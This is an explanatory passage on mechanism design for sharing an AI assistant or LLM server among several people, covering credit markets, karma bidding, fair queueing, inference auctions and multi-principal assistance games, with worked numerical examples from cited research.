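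In one example, three people, here named Ana, Ben and Chloe, share an assistant with one overnight slot and two daytime slots. Each can use only one slot. Ana and Ben much prefer the overnight slot, and Chloe much prefers a daytime slot. The market works when each person has a fixed budget of 1 credit. The overnight slot costs 2 credits and the daytime slots are free, so Ana and Ben each buy a 50% chance of the overnight slot, and whoever doesn't get it takes a daytime slot. Chloe takes the other daytime slot.

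Suppose instead that each person owns a one-third chance of the overnight slot and a two-thirds chance of a daytime slot, and has a budget equal to what those chances are worth. If daytime slots are free, Ana and Ben can each afford only a one-third chance of the overnight slot, whatever it costs, because their own third is all they have of value to sell. Chloe doesn't want her third, but neither of them can afford it, so it goes unsold.

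If a daytime slot costs 1 credit, Ana and Ben can each buy exactly half of the overnight slot only when it costs 4. Everyone's endowment is then worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 credits. Ana and Ben spend all their credits on the overnight slot, and Chloe spends 1 credit on a daytime slot. She can't use a second slot, so she leaves her other credit unspent and the other daytime slot goes unsold. These prices are therefore not an equilibrium, because in equilibrium an unsold slot would be free.

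Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2019), in *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium*, solve this by giving people some fixed income as well. Each person's budget is

*α* + (1 − *α*) × the market value of their endowment

where *α* is a number from 0 to 1. With *α* = 1, everyone has the same fixed budget, and with *α* = 0, all income comes from endowments. Under standard assumptions about preferences, Echenique and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any *α* above zero.

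With *α* = 0.1 in the example, the overnight slot costs 0.5 credits and the daytime slots are free. Each endowment is worth 0.5/3, or about 0.17 credits, so each person has a budget of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.25 credits, which buys half of the overnight slot. Ana and Ben now each have a 50% chance of getting that slot instead of 33%, and Chloe is certain to get a daytime slot. A smaller *α* lowers the price as well as the fixed income, so the fixed income here is always at least a third of each person's budget.

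The organiser can choose *α* small enough that nobody does noticeably worse than by keeping their endowment. This nearly satisfies the sharing incentive, but it can leave some envy. If Ana owns the only overnight slot and Ben wants it too, either he envies her or she has to give up something she owns. Echenique and colleagues show that, in a market for slots like this one, Ben can envy Ana only if her endowment is worth more than his at the market's prices. An office that gives everyone the same endowment therefore avoids envy.

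## Repeated bidding with artificial credits

Unlike the lending rules, bidding can show which hours matter most to people if they have limited credits and use the assistant often. A high bid today leaves fewer credits for later, so people have a reason to save their credits for those hours.

### One token for two days

Elokda and colleagues illustrate this with their motorway priority lanes, which have room for half of the drivers each day. On any day, a driver is equally likely to have low or high urgency. Each driver gets one token, valid for one trip in the priority lanes on either of two days. If too many drivers offer tokens on the same day, a lottery decides who gets in, and only the winners give up their tokens.

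The tokens expire after the second day, so everyone who still has one should use it then. On the first day, drivers must decide whether to use their token or save it. Let *L* and *H* be the values of a priority trip to a driver with low and high urgency, and let *p* be the chance that a token saved for the second day gets its owner into the lanes. Drivers don't yet know how urgent their second trip will be, so a saved token is worth *p*(*L* + *H*)/2 on average.

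Drivers who offer a token and lose the lottery still have it. Offering it on the first day is therefore better exactly when today's trip is worth more than *p*(*L* + *H*)/2:

- With high urgency, it always is, because *H* is more than the average of *L* and *H*, and *p* is at most 1.
- With low urgency, waiting is better if *L* is less than *p*(*L* + *H*)/2. The least favourable case for waiting is when nobody uses a token on the first day. Everyone then competes for the second day's places, and *p* is 1/2. Waiting is still better if *L* < (*L* + *H*)/4, which means *H* > 3*L*.

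If high urgency is worth more than three times as much as low urgency, a driver therefore does best to use the token on the first day only when in a hurry, whatever the other drivers do. If the ratio is between one and three, this is still best as long as the others do the same. Half of them then use their tokens on the first day, so the rest are certain to get in on the second.

With *L* = 1 and *H* = 5, a driver gains 4 on average over the two days. Random access would give 3, and always admitting the drivers in a hurry would give 5. The token gives less than 5 because on the second day drivers use it whether they are in a hurry or not.

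### A budget of urgent claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that this shortfall becomes small when a rule links many decisions. Suppose Ana has an urgent job on one day in four. Over 20 days, she must label exactly five days urgent and 15 ordinary, and the assistant treats her labels as true. If she labels an ordinary day urgent, she has one fewer urgent label for a day when she needs it more.

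Sometimes she has to lie to meet the budget. If she has seven urgent days, she has to mislabel two of them. The number of urgent days typically differs from five by about two, or 10% of the 20 days. Over 2,000 days, the typical difference is only 1% of the days, because this percentage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days.

The theorem covers any target rule that is Pareto efficient in terms of people's average benefits. As the number of linked decisions grows, labelling as honestly as possible becomes an equilibrium, and everyone's average benefit approaches what the target rule would give if everyone were honest. With three or more people, Jackson and Sonnenschein add a check for groups who coordinate their labels, and replace suspicious labels with random ones. When decisions come one after another, people must also be patient enough to care about later ones.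 Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, found that the original definition of near-honesty allowed too few lies. The theorem holds under a looser definition, in which the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

The office has to know how often each person has urgent work, which is difficult in practice. If it asks Ana, whose work is urgent one day in four, she has a reason to say every other day.

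### Auctions with a fixed budget

In 2021 Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer analysed a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose an assistant has one overnight slot to give out on each of *T* nights. Each person has a fair share *α* of the nights, with the shares adding up to 1, and starts with *αT* credits. Each night the highest bidder gets the slot and spends the credits they bid, as in Feeding America's auctions, but nobody gets the spent credits back.

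Gorokh and colleagues judge the result by ideal utility, the most a person could get if they freely chose which nights to win, up to their fair share. Let *V* be the value of the slot to that person on a random night, and *ρ*(*V*) the chance that they get it when it is worth *V*. Ideal utility per night is the largest possible value of

E[*V* × *ρ*(*V*)], provided that E[*ρ*(*V*)] ≤ *α*

where E stands for the average over nights.

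Suppose Ana is one of 20 people with equal shares, so *α* is 5%. The slot is worth 10 to her on 2% of nights, 5 on another 10%, and 1 on the rest. Ideally she would win every night worth 10 and take the remaining 3% of her share from nights worth 5. That gives her an average of 0.02 × 10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.35 a night, or 350 over 1,000 nights. If the 20 people simply took turns, she would get 50 nights worth 1.58 each on average, or 79 in total. Her ideal utility depends only on her own values, so nobody has to compare them with Ben's.

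### Securing half of ideal utility

Ana can secure about half of her ideal utility by bidding 2 credits on each of her best 5% of nights, even if the other 19 people conspire against her. She has 50 credits and about 50 such nights. The others have 950 credits between them and must spend more than 2 to outbid her, so they can block at most 475 of the 1,000 nights. They don't know which nights matter to her, so on average they leave at least half of her best nights open. She wins those nights unless she runs out of credits, which happens only after she has won 25.

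No other fixed bid secures more in a large group. If Ana always bids 4, she has enough credits for only 12 nights. If she always bids 1, the others can bid slightly more almost every night.

*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to 2 − √2, about 59%, by making the bids unpredictable. On each of her best nights, Ana bids a random amount between 0 and 1 + √2 credits, about 2.41. Suppose the others bid the same amount *b*, between 1 and 2.41, every night. Their credits last for about 1/*b* of the nights. During that time they beat Ana with probability *b*/2.41, and afterwards she always wins. She therefore loses (1/*b*) × (*b*/2.41) = 41% of her best nights, whatever *b* is. With a higher maximum bid, she would lose fewer nights but exceed her budget. If the others bid 1 throughout, a maximum of 2.41 already uses her entire budget, which is an average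 of one credit per best night.

The guarantee is worth more to someone whose needs vary. For Ana, 59% of ideal utility is 205, compared with 79 from taking turns. If the slot were worth 1 to her every night, taking turns would give her the full ideal utility of 50, while the auction would guarantee only about 29.

No rule can give everyone their ideal utility, either. Suppose each of the 20 people needs the slot on a random 5% of nights and has no use for it otherwise. Nobody needs it on 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of nights, so even a planner who knew everyone's needs could give them only 64% of their ideal utility on average. If the group grows to n people who each need the slot on 1/n of nights, this limit falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

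### Jobs that run for many nights

The best possible guarantee is lower for jobs that can't be interrupted, such as telescope observations. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023) prove in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* that when people need a resource for several rounds in a row, no allocation rule without money can guarantee everyone more than half of their ideal utility.

Suppose 20 people share a machine, and each occasionally has a job that takes 100 hours and is lost if it can't start at once. Someone with the machine to themselves would go an average of 1,900 hours between jobs, so they would use it 5% of the time, which is their fair share. With all 20 people, the machine sits idle for an average of 95 hours before somebody has a job. It then runs for 100 hours, and any other job that comes up during that time is lost. The machine is busy for 100 of every 195 hours,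 so on average people get 51% of their ideal utility, and this falls towards 50% in larger groups.

Banerjee and colleagues reach the limit of one half by setting a minimum bid for longer reservations. Without one, somebody could bid during a quiet hour and reserve the machine for months with very few credits. If the minimum is *r* credits per round, a person can secure the smaller of 1/*r* and 1 − 1/*r* of their ideal utility. The best minimum is 2, which secures half. An assistant's jobs are often easier to pause than a telescope's, so this limit may matter less for an assistant.

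### Simpler choices and equilibria

The strategies above protect Ana against everyone else, but they aren't generally her best reply when the others use them too. In *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) designed a rule under which a single strategy has both properties. Each person may ask for the slot on slightly more than their fair share of nights, and every request uses up a token, even if it fails. The planner chooses among the people who ask, using probabilities fixed in advance. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to ask on their best nights, and each person gets at least 63% of their ideal utility. Someone who follows this strategy still gets at least half if the others collude.

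*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plain lottery among the people who ask, in which only the winner pays. If *k* people ask, the winner pays 8/3 × *k*/(*k* + 1) credits, which is 1.33 with no rivals, 1.78 with one and 2 with two. The lower price on nights when few people ask helps budgets last longer, and people who collude to block somebody by asking on the same night pay more when they win. Asking on one's best nights secures 62.5% of ideal utility. But if everyone does this, they all have credits left over and would rather ask more often. Raising the prices by about 2% fixes this when shares are equal.

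### The 1.283 bound

In *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, Csóka (September 2026) returned to the ordinary auction and let bids depend on how many credits and rounds are left. Each person can then secure what Csóka calls a fair floor. In a group of *n* people with equal shares, Ana's floor is one copy's share of the total value if *n* copies of her shared the slot and each night went to the copy who valued it most.

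Suppose four people share the slot and its value to Ana each night is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The highest of four such values averages 8, so her floor is a quarter of that, or 2 per night. Taking turns would give her 1.25, and her ideal utility is 2.19. The floor is at least 63% of ideal utility for any pattern of needs.

Csóka proves that in any equilibrium over a long enough run, no other way of allocating the slot could make everyone more than 28.3% better off at once. This bound doesn't require a common unit of value. It doesn't exclude a rule that would help one person enormously and leave the others slightly worse off, as truthful triage did for Ana in the first example.

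| Rule | Strategy | Ideal utility secured against collusion | An equilibrium if everyone does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Bid 2 on best nights | 50% | No |
| First-price auction | Bid randomly up to 2.41 on best nights | 59% | No |
| Limited requests | Ask on best nights | 50% | Yes |
| Requests with subsidies | Ask on best nights | 62.5% | No |
| The same with prices about 2% higher | Ask on best nights | 61% | Yes |
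| First-price auction | Adjust bids to credits and rounds left | 63% | Not proved |

(The percentages are for large groups and many rounds.)

All of these guarantees assume that a person's need on one night is independent of their need on the next. A two-week deadline breaks this assumption, and others could time their bids to block Ana during those two weeks. Csóka's equilibrium result also assumes that everyone knows how often the others have urgent work, though a person needs to know only their own pattern to secure the floor.

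### Karma mechanisms

A fixed budget of credits eventually runs out if the auction keeps going. Karma mechanisms avoid this by recycling the credits. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which credits pass from people who take a resource to people who yield it. These credits, called karma, can't be bought, so wealth doesn't help people get them.

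A later version redistributes the credits bidders spend in each round among everybody, much as Feeding America does at midnight. The total number of credits stays the same, so the bidding can go on indefinitely.

In a model with a very large population and one resource, Elokda and colleagues prove that everyone with equal rights gets the same number of turns in equilibrium, at the times that are most urgent for them. As in Course Match, multiplying all of a person's scores by ten doesn't change what they get. In a simulated rush hour with 9,000 drivers, they compare karma with a system that always serves the most urgent drivers. That system never lets in drivers whose urgency is moderate every day. Under karma, these drivers give up some of the most popular departure times and get more of the others.

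In the same model, people do at least as well with one karma account for several resources as with separate accounts, because they still have enough karma to get their fair share of each. But the researchers warn that some people might harm their health by accepting a colder home in exchange for faster journeys.

### An experiment with 400 people

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested karma on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants played in 20 groups of 20, and each started with 9 karma. In each of 50 rounds, the program paired them at random to compete for a resource. The higher bidder gave up the karma they had bid and scored points equal to their urgency in that round. The whole group then shared that karma equally. Participants with higher scores earned more money.

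The researchers varied the distribution of urgency and the bidding rules. In half of the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability, while in the others it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Within each half, some groups could bid any amount of karma they had, and the others could bid only nothing or half of it.

| Urgency | Bids allowed | Average gain over random allocation | Gain if the more urgent person always won |
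|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 33% |
| 1 or 5 | Any amount | 5.4% | 33% |
| 1 or 9 | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 50% |
| 1 or 9 | Any amount | 8.3% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than they would have under random allocation but captured only about a sixth of the possible gain. The most common mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. People whose bids were, on average, within one unit of the theoretical best captured nearly all of the gain. In a separate test, 28 graduate students from a game theory class also came close to the theoretical result. Letting people choose between only two bids worked about as well as letting them bid any amount.

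The researchers also ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Nine of the ten did better with karma, though this doesn't mean that 90% of people gained. The third-lowest tenth finished about 2% below the average for random allocation, whereas the same tenth under random allocation finished 13% below it through bad luck alone.

The bottom tenth did worse than under random allocation, finishing 52% below the random average instead of 34%. Most of them had stopped playing, and the program bid zero for them. Excluding the 23 people who dropped out, the bottom tenth did about as well as under random allocation. In an office, someone on leave loses nothing by not bidding, but a busy person who never learns how the credits work could lose a lot.

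Karma also did worse than a simulated version of Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule, even when that rule gave people half or double the right number of urgent claims. But the simulated players made no mistakes, so the comparison favours that rule.

### When saved credits aren't enough

Bidding with credits accounts for changes in a person's urgency, but not for a need that is always greater than other people's. If every job of Ana's is five times as important as Ben's, they still get the same number of nights under karma. Elokda and colleagues respond by giving some people larger access rights, such as those who provide emergency care. If Ana's right is twice Ben's and they are the only users, she gets two credits from each redistribution for every one he gets, and can win about two-thirds of the nights. People have a reason to exaggerate their needs when the office sets these rights, as they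 do with other budgets sized by need.

An emergency can also come just after someone has spent their credits. Redistribution refills the account, but perhaps not in time. If everyone bids well, this is rare enough that it reduces karma's possible gain by less than 1% in the experiment's setting. That small average loss doesn't help someone who faces a disaster with an empty account. An office could lend credits, as Feeding America does, or hold back a few slots for emergencies that it can check.

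Hoarding is another problem, because someone who rarely bids can save enough credits to win every night for weeks, while everyone else has fewer to bid with. A cap on savings, such as the 18 credits (twice the starting amount) used in the karma experiment, prevents this. But people at the cap gain nothing by letting others go first, so they may as well bid on nights that hardly matter to them.

Bidding mistakes are most serious when the budget is fixed. If Ben spends all his credits on a trivial job in the first week, he can't win a contested night again. Karma lets him recover. In a group of 20 where the winners pay a total of 30 credits each round, his equal share is 1.5 credits, so he has 6 again after four rounds. People can also avoid some mistakes if they don't have to choose an amount. The researchers suggest having each person decide only whether to bid, while a program works out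 how much. For example, an assistant could ask Ben whether his job can wait until tomorrow.

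## Queues for shared language-model servers

A language-model server has to select the next request far too often for a person to decide each time, so it needs a rule. The rule could give everyone equal service, slow every task down equally, or let people bid for a place in the queue.

### How requests share a server

A server first processes a request's prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each generation step can add a token to many answers, so the server runs requests in batches. When one request finishes, a waiting request takes its place. The server caches intermediate results for each request's text in memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new token. The size of this cache limits how many requests fit in a batch. Requests that begin with the same text can share the cached results for that text.

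An allowance of a million tokens can therefore take very different amounts of computing to serve. Output tokens usually take more than input tokens because the server has to write them in sequence. Long texts also slow the writing. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, ran batches of 32 requests and lengthened the text behind each one from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each writing step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long with two of the three models they tested, but only 1.1 times as long with the third, which compresses what it stores. Since all the requests in a batch advance together, one person's long document slows the answers for everyone else in the batch. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, add that the amount of computing depends on the hardware and on what is already in the cache.

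### Equal service

Many servers take requests in the order they arrive, so a client who sends thousands of them delays everyone else. Providers often respond by limiting each client's requests per minute. These limits restrict a busy client even when the server has spare capacity, and they treat a request of 200 tokens the same as one of 2,000.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed the Virtual Token Counter, which serves whoever has received least:

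1. Each client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When there is room in the batch, the server takes the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
3. It adds a charge to that client's counter for each input token, and usually a larger charge for each output token as it writes the answer. It doesn't need to know in advance how long the answer will be.
4. When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients who are waiting.

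Suppose an input token counts as 1 and an output token as 2. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens then adds 2,000 to the client's counter. If Ana comes back from a morning off with a counter of 10,000, while Ben and Chloe are waiting with 50,000 and 52,000, the server raises hers to 50,000. Without this step, she would go ahead of both of them until her counter caught up. But she also gets no credit for leaving the server to them that morning, just as under max-min fairness in each round.

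Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the difference in service between two clients while both have requests waiting. If a batch holds 10,000 tokens, each output token counts as 2 units of service, and prompts are no longer than a batch, the difference never exceeds 40,000 units, however long the clients wait. No rule that fills the batch whenever it can and never interrupts a request can guarantee a difference of less than 20,000 units.

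A client gains nothing by flooding the server, because the extra requests just wait. The rule doesn't take urgency into account, so clients have no reason to exaggerate it. An operator can give some clients a larger share by making their counters rise more slowly.

### Equal slowdown

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and the delays add up. Lee and colleagues therefore measure a task's slowdown:

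slowdown = (running time on the shared server + waiting time) / running time alone

If two tasks would take 10 and 100 minutes if each ran alone, a slowdown of 3 means they take 30 and 300 minutes. Each task gets all the computing it requires, so the longer one receives ten times as much in total. Equal slowdown defines need as the amount of work a task takes, as proportional division did for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but the server measures the work instead of asking people to estimate it.

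A busy server slows everyone down, even if it treats them all fairly. Lee and colleagues correct for this with normalised slowdown, which divides the service a task was entitled to under equal sharing by the service it received. A value of 1 means the task got its fair share, and a higher value means it got less.

Suppose the two tasks arrive together at a server that can run one task at full speed or two at half speed:

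| | Task | Finished after | Slowdown | Normalised slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task first | 10 minutes | 110 minutes | 11 | 6 |
| | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal sharing | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| | 100 minutes | 110 minutes | 1.1 | 1 |

When the long task goes first, the short one waits for 100 minutes while entitled to half the server, then runs for 10 minutes while entitled to all of it. It was entitled to 50 + 10 = 60 minutes of work and received 10, a ratio of 6.

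Lee and colleagues' system, Duru, gives priority to the tasks with the highest normalised slowdown. It uses earlier measurements on the same hardware to estimate how long each completed step would have taken if run alone, with an average error of less than 2% in their checks. It doesn't have to predict how much work remains.

Duru also makes exceptions to the memory limit when the cache is full, admitting a waiting agent once that agent's normalised slowdown reaches 1. Many servers keep an agent's text in the cache while the agent uses a tool such as a web browser, to avoid reprocessing it later. This can prevent other agents from starting. In one test, keeping the text reduced the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, which only 1% of tasks exceed, from 6.6 to 10.7.

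Lee and colleagues replayed recorded work by coding agents in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Compared with a leading system designed for agents, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by an average of 44.4%. The reduction ranged from 13.8% to 79.5% in 14 combinations, but in the other one this measure increased because long prompts kept interrupting the writing of answers. Throughput, the amount of work the server completed, was between 91.8% and 127.4% of the other system's. A server could therefore avoid much of the unfairness with little or sometimes no loss of throughput.

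### Splitting a job in two

Duru's definition of a fair share depends on the number of running jobs, which users can change. Each job starts with a root agent, which may create subagents. The server's capacity consists of workers, each running a copy of the model. Under the equal-share reference, every root agent is entitled to the same fraction of the workers and divides it among its subagents.

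With 4 workers and 4 jobs, each job's share is 4/4 = 1 worker. If Ben divides his job in two and launches a root agent for each half, there are 5 jobs with 4/5 = 0.8 workers each. Ben is then entitled to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 workers, and each of the other three users to 0.8. With 12 root agents, he would be entitled to 12 × 4/15 = 3.2 workers, leaving 0.8 for the other three combined. Creating more subagents under a single root wouldn't increase his share.

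If everyone splits their job in two, there are eight jobs with half a worker each, so every user has one worker again. They may be worse off than before, because both halves of a job might have to read the same documents. Inflated claims had much the same result in the first example, but here nobody has to say anything false. Duru's tests replayed recorded work, so they don't measure how people would respond to this incentive.

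An office could prevent the problem by dividing capacity among people first and then among each person's jobs. The Virtual Token Counter already works this way if each client has only one account. A public service would also have to stop people from opening several accounts, which is harder without an employer's staff list.

### Bidding for a place in the queue

Neither equal service nor equal slowdown accounts for how much a delay matters. Many providers sell faster service at two or three fixed prices, which distinguishes only crudely between requests. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, instead let users bid real money for each request. Users bid what it would be worth to them to move the request from the back of the queue to the front, and a place halfway along is valued at half that amount.

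The auction groups requests that begin with the same text and ranks each group by its average bid. It then ranks the requests within each group in the same way. Serving the highest bids first without grouping would waste computation. If two people ask about the same long contract, the server should answer them one after the other, while the contract is still in its cache.

Suppose Ana bids $8 and Ben bids $2 to ask about the same contract, and Chloe bids $6 to ask about something else. Ana and Ben's bids average $5, so Chloe goes first, even though Ana bid the most.

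| | Bid | Place | Value of the place | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | $6 | First | $6 | $5 | $1 |
| Ana | $8 | Second | $4 | $1 | $3 |
| Ben | $2 | Third | $0 | $0 | $0 |

People pay for the harm their bid does to others, not the amount they bid. If Chloe had bid nothing, Ana would have gone first and Ben second, and together they would have gotten $8 + $1 = $9 of value. With Chloe's bid, they get $4 + $0 = $4, so Chloe pays the difference of $5. Ana pays $1, because Ben would have been second if Ana had bid nothing. Ben's bid doesn't change anyone's place, so he pays nothing.

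These payments make the auction strategy-proof for a single round. If Ana exaggerates and bids $12, her group's average rises to $7 and she goes first. Going first is worth $8 to her, but she now pays $6 for the harm to Ben and Chloe, so her net gain falls from $3 to $2. Harris and colleagues leave open how to prevent groups of users from coordinating their bids.

In the basic tests, the auction produced 12% to 18.6% more total value than a schedule that grouped requests in the same way but ignored bids, and the average wait hardly changed. The auction achieved about 80% of the value that ranking requests by bid alone would have produced. But that ranking made the average wait up to 12 times as long, because the server kept having to reprocess texts.

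The simulation used random numbers as bids and assumed that they were honest. The gain also depends on who cares about speed. It rose to about 100% when all the bids above zero came from one group of requests that shared a text. If all requests were equally urgent, there would be no gain.

### Bidding with a limited budget

Honest bidding can be a mistake for someone who bids in many rounds on a budget. Suppose Chloe has $5 for the day. Going first costs $5 in either the morning or the afternoon, and is worth $6 to her in the morning and $20 in the afternoon. If she bids honestly in the morning, she gains $1 and has nothing left for the afternoon. If she waits until the afternoon to bid, she gains $15.

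Harris and colleagues designed an automatic bidder to handle this. Users tell it their budget and what speed is worth for each request, and it bids

value / (1 + *μ*)

where *μ* starts at zero. After each round it adds *η* × (payment − target) to *μ*, but never lets *μ* fall below zero. The target is the budget divided by the number of rounds, and *η* controls how quickly the bidder reacts.

With $600 for 60 rounds, the target is $10 a round. Suppose *η* is 0.05. If the first round costs $20, *μ* rises to 0.5 and the program bids two-thirds of each request's value. If the next round costs $4, *μ* falls to 0.2 and the program bids 83%.

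Over many rounds, the bidder does almost as well on average as someone who knew every round in advance. As with the guarantees for artificial credits, the proof doesn't cover a rush before a deadline.

When several users relied on automatic bidders, total value fell by about 10% on average. The bidders reduce their bids by different amounts, which can put a less valuable request ahead of a more valuable one. If Ana's budget is tight and her bidder offers a quarter of each request's value, it bids $5 for a request worth $20 and loses to Ben's $6 request.

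### Why budgets break truthful auctions

Money can make a rule both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, but that assumes people can pay what they bid. In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) study auctions of two or more identical items, such as hours of an agent's time. Each bidder values every item equally, and only that bidder knows this value and their own budget. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no auction without random choices can be strategy-proof and always Pareto efficient if bidders never pay more than their budget or than the items are worth to them, and the auction doesn't pay out more than it takes in.

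An example shows what goes wrong. Two hours are for sale, and each hour is worth $10 to both Ben and Chloe, but Ben has only $4 and Chloe has $5. In what economists call a clinching auction, the price per hour rises gradually, and a bidder secures an hour as soon as the others can no longer afford everything that is left:

1. Just above $2, Ben can afford only one hour. Chloe is therefore sure of the other, buys it for $2 and has $3 left.
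2. Just above $3, Chloe can't afford a second hour, so Ben buys it for $3.

Now suppose Ben claims to have $4.80. Chloe can't secure her hour until the price reaches $2.40, which leaves her with $2.60, so she drops out sooner and Ben gets his hour for $2.60. By exaggerating his budget, he makes Chloe spend more on the first hour, which saves him 40 cents on the second.

If the auctioneer knows everyone's budget, this trick is impossible, and the same auction is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. It may suit an office where the finance department sets each team's budget. If budgets are private, an auction could use random choices, as *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) proposes. Dobzinski and colleagues mention auctions that work when each person wants only one item, but most users of an assistant want many hours.

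### Markets and lotteries when wealth is unequal

Even when everyone bids honestly, an auction can give a resource to someone who values it less than another bidder does. If Ben values an overnight computing slot at $90 but has only $40, he loses to someone who values it at $55 and can pay. Che, Gale and Kim (2012) show in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* that a lottery can do better than a market in this situation, as long as the winners can resell.

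Suppose 400 people want 100 slots. The value each person places on a slot and the money they have are both spread evenly from $0 to $100, and people with more money don't value slots more highly.

| Method | Average value of a slot to whoever ends up with it |
|---|---|
| Slots go to the 100 people who value them most | $87.50 |
| Free lottery with resale | $78.30 |
| Sale at the market price | $75 |
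| Free lottery without resale | $50 |

The market price is $50, because half of the people value a slot at more than that and half of those have $50 to spend. Nobody with less than $50 gets a slot.

In the lottery with resale, the resale price settles at about $57. About 57 of the 100 winners value their slot at less than that and sell it to people who value it more. The other 43 keep theirs, and the lottery does better because about 25 of them could not have paid $57. Without resale, winners who hardly want their slots keep them.

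Che and colleagues prove that selling an item by lottery below the market price always beats the market if winners can resell and some people who value the item highly can't quite afford the market price. Lowering the lottery price improves the result further. Without resale, the lottery does worse than the market in their model, and lowering its price makes it worse still.

This partly answers the worry that shares of Altman's universal basic compute would go to people who can pay. Some shares would, but people with little money who have an important use for their share could keep it.

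Resale also attracts people who want a slot only to sell it for a profit, as Che and Gale pointed out in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership* (2006). If 400 people with no use for a slot joined the lottery, the average value would fall from $78.30 to $76.60. Opening several accounts would have a similar effect. In a simplified version of their model, Che and colleagues find that when poor people's budgets are tight enough, it can be best to tax resale until speculation is no longer profitable and give some of the revenue to people who stay out of the lottery.

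Kim and Lee, in *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable*, find that if an organiser can see how much money people have, giving priority to the poorest and allowing resale is more efficient than a lottery with resale. If the organiser has to pay to check people's budgets, the best rule in *Financial constraints and verification* (2021) offers poorer people larger discounts and checks some of them at random, because the discounts give people a reason to understate their wealth.

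### What a bid says about need

All of these totals treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ana, who is wealthy, bids $20 for holiday ideas, while Ben, who spends $10 a day on food, bids $10 for help with a hospital form. Ben could bid $20 only by going without food. Ana's bid is higher because money matters less to her, and her request is far less urgent by Scanlon's standard. Serving her first would still count as an increase in total value, both in the auction and under the measure behind the gains of 12% to 18.6%.

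Resale has the same weakness. Ben might win a slot he badly needs and sell it to pay the rent. Any such sale is an improvement in Che and colleagues' model, because the buyer puts a higher dollar value on the slot than Ben does.

Money is a better guide when people have similar amounts of it, or when one person is choosing between their own requests. If Ben bids $10 for the hospital form and $1 for a birthday poem, the assistant can be fairly sure which he wants first.

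When an employer pays, bids for priority in the queue reflect departmental budgets instead of personal wealth. A sales department with $10,000 a month can outbid a safety team with $500, even if sales is making routine slides and the safety team is investigating an accident.

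## Assistants that judge competing requests

An assistant that allocates by need has to work out whose request matters most, often from little more than what people write and do. An early model of this problem was based on the assistance game, in which a robot works for one person and learns what that person wants by watching them. The person and the robot share a goal, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot well.

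*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that serves several people. Each person first does some of the work, and the robot infers their preferences from how they do it. The robot then tries to maximise everyone's total payoff. But each person can influence the robot in their own favour by working differently from how they would like to.

Suppose an assistant watches how Ana and Ben each divide a ten-hour day between research and paperwork, then copies the average. Ana does 6 hours of research. Ben likes to do 2 and wants the assistant to do the same, but if he does 2, the assistant will do 4. He can lower the average by doing less research himself, though even if he does none, the assistant will still do 3 hours. If Ana did only 3 hours, Ben could do 1, and the assistant would do the 2 he wants.

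In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a widely used family of learning methods has this weakness, and that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. In the first paper's experiment, two simulated people moved around a grid of 30 squares with three kinds of feature. One person liked the first two kinds. Honesty was the best strategy the program found when the other person liked only the first kind, but a misleading route was better when the other liked only the third.

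### Gibbard's theorem

A cleverer rule can't remove this problem in general. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that if people can have any preferences and the rule leaves nothing to chance, only two kinds of rule are strategy-proof: those with at most two possible outcomes, and dictatorships. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use lotteries. A strategy-proof rule then amounts to drawing one of several simpler rules at random, each of which either has only two possible outcomes or lets one person choose from a menu. (Hylland's theorem, which leaves only random dictatorships, also requires Pareto efficiency.)

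The theorem doesn't apply if preferences have a simple enough structure. If everyone has an ideal number of research hours, the assistant can copy the middle person's number instead of the average. With Ana at 6 hours, Chloe at 5 and Ben at 2, it does 5, and Ben can't lower that by doing none. The theorem doesn't apply to the uniform rule for a similar reason. But Fickinger and colleagues point out that many real tasks have several very different good solutions. They also rule out payments, the other common way around the theorem.

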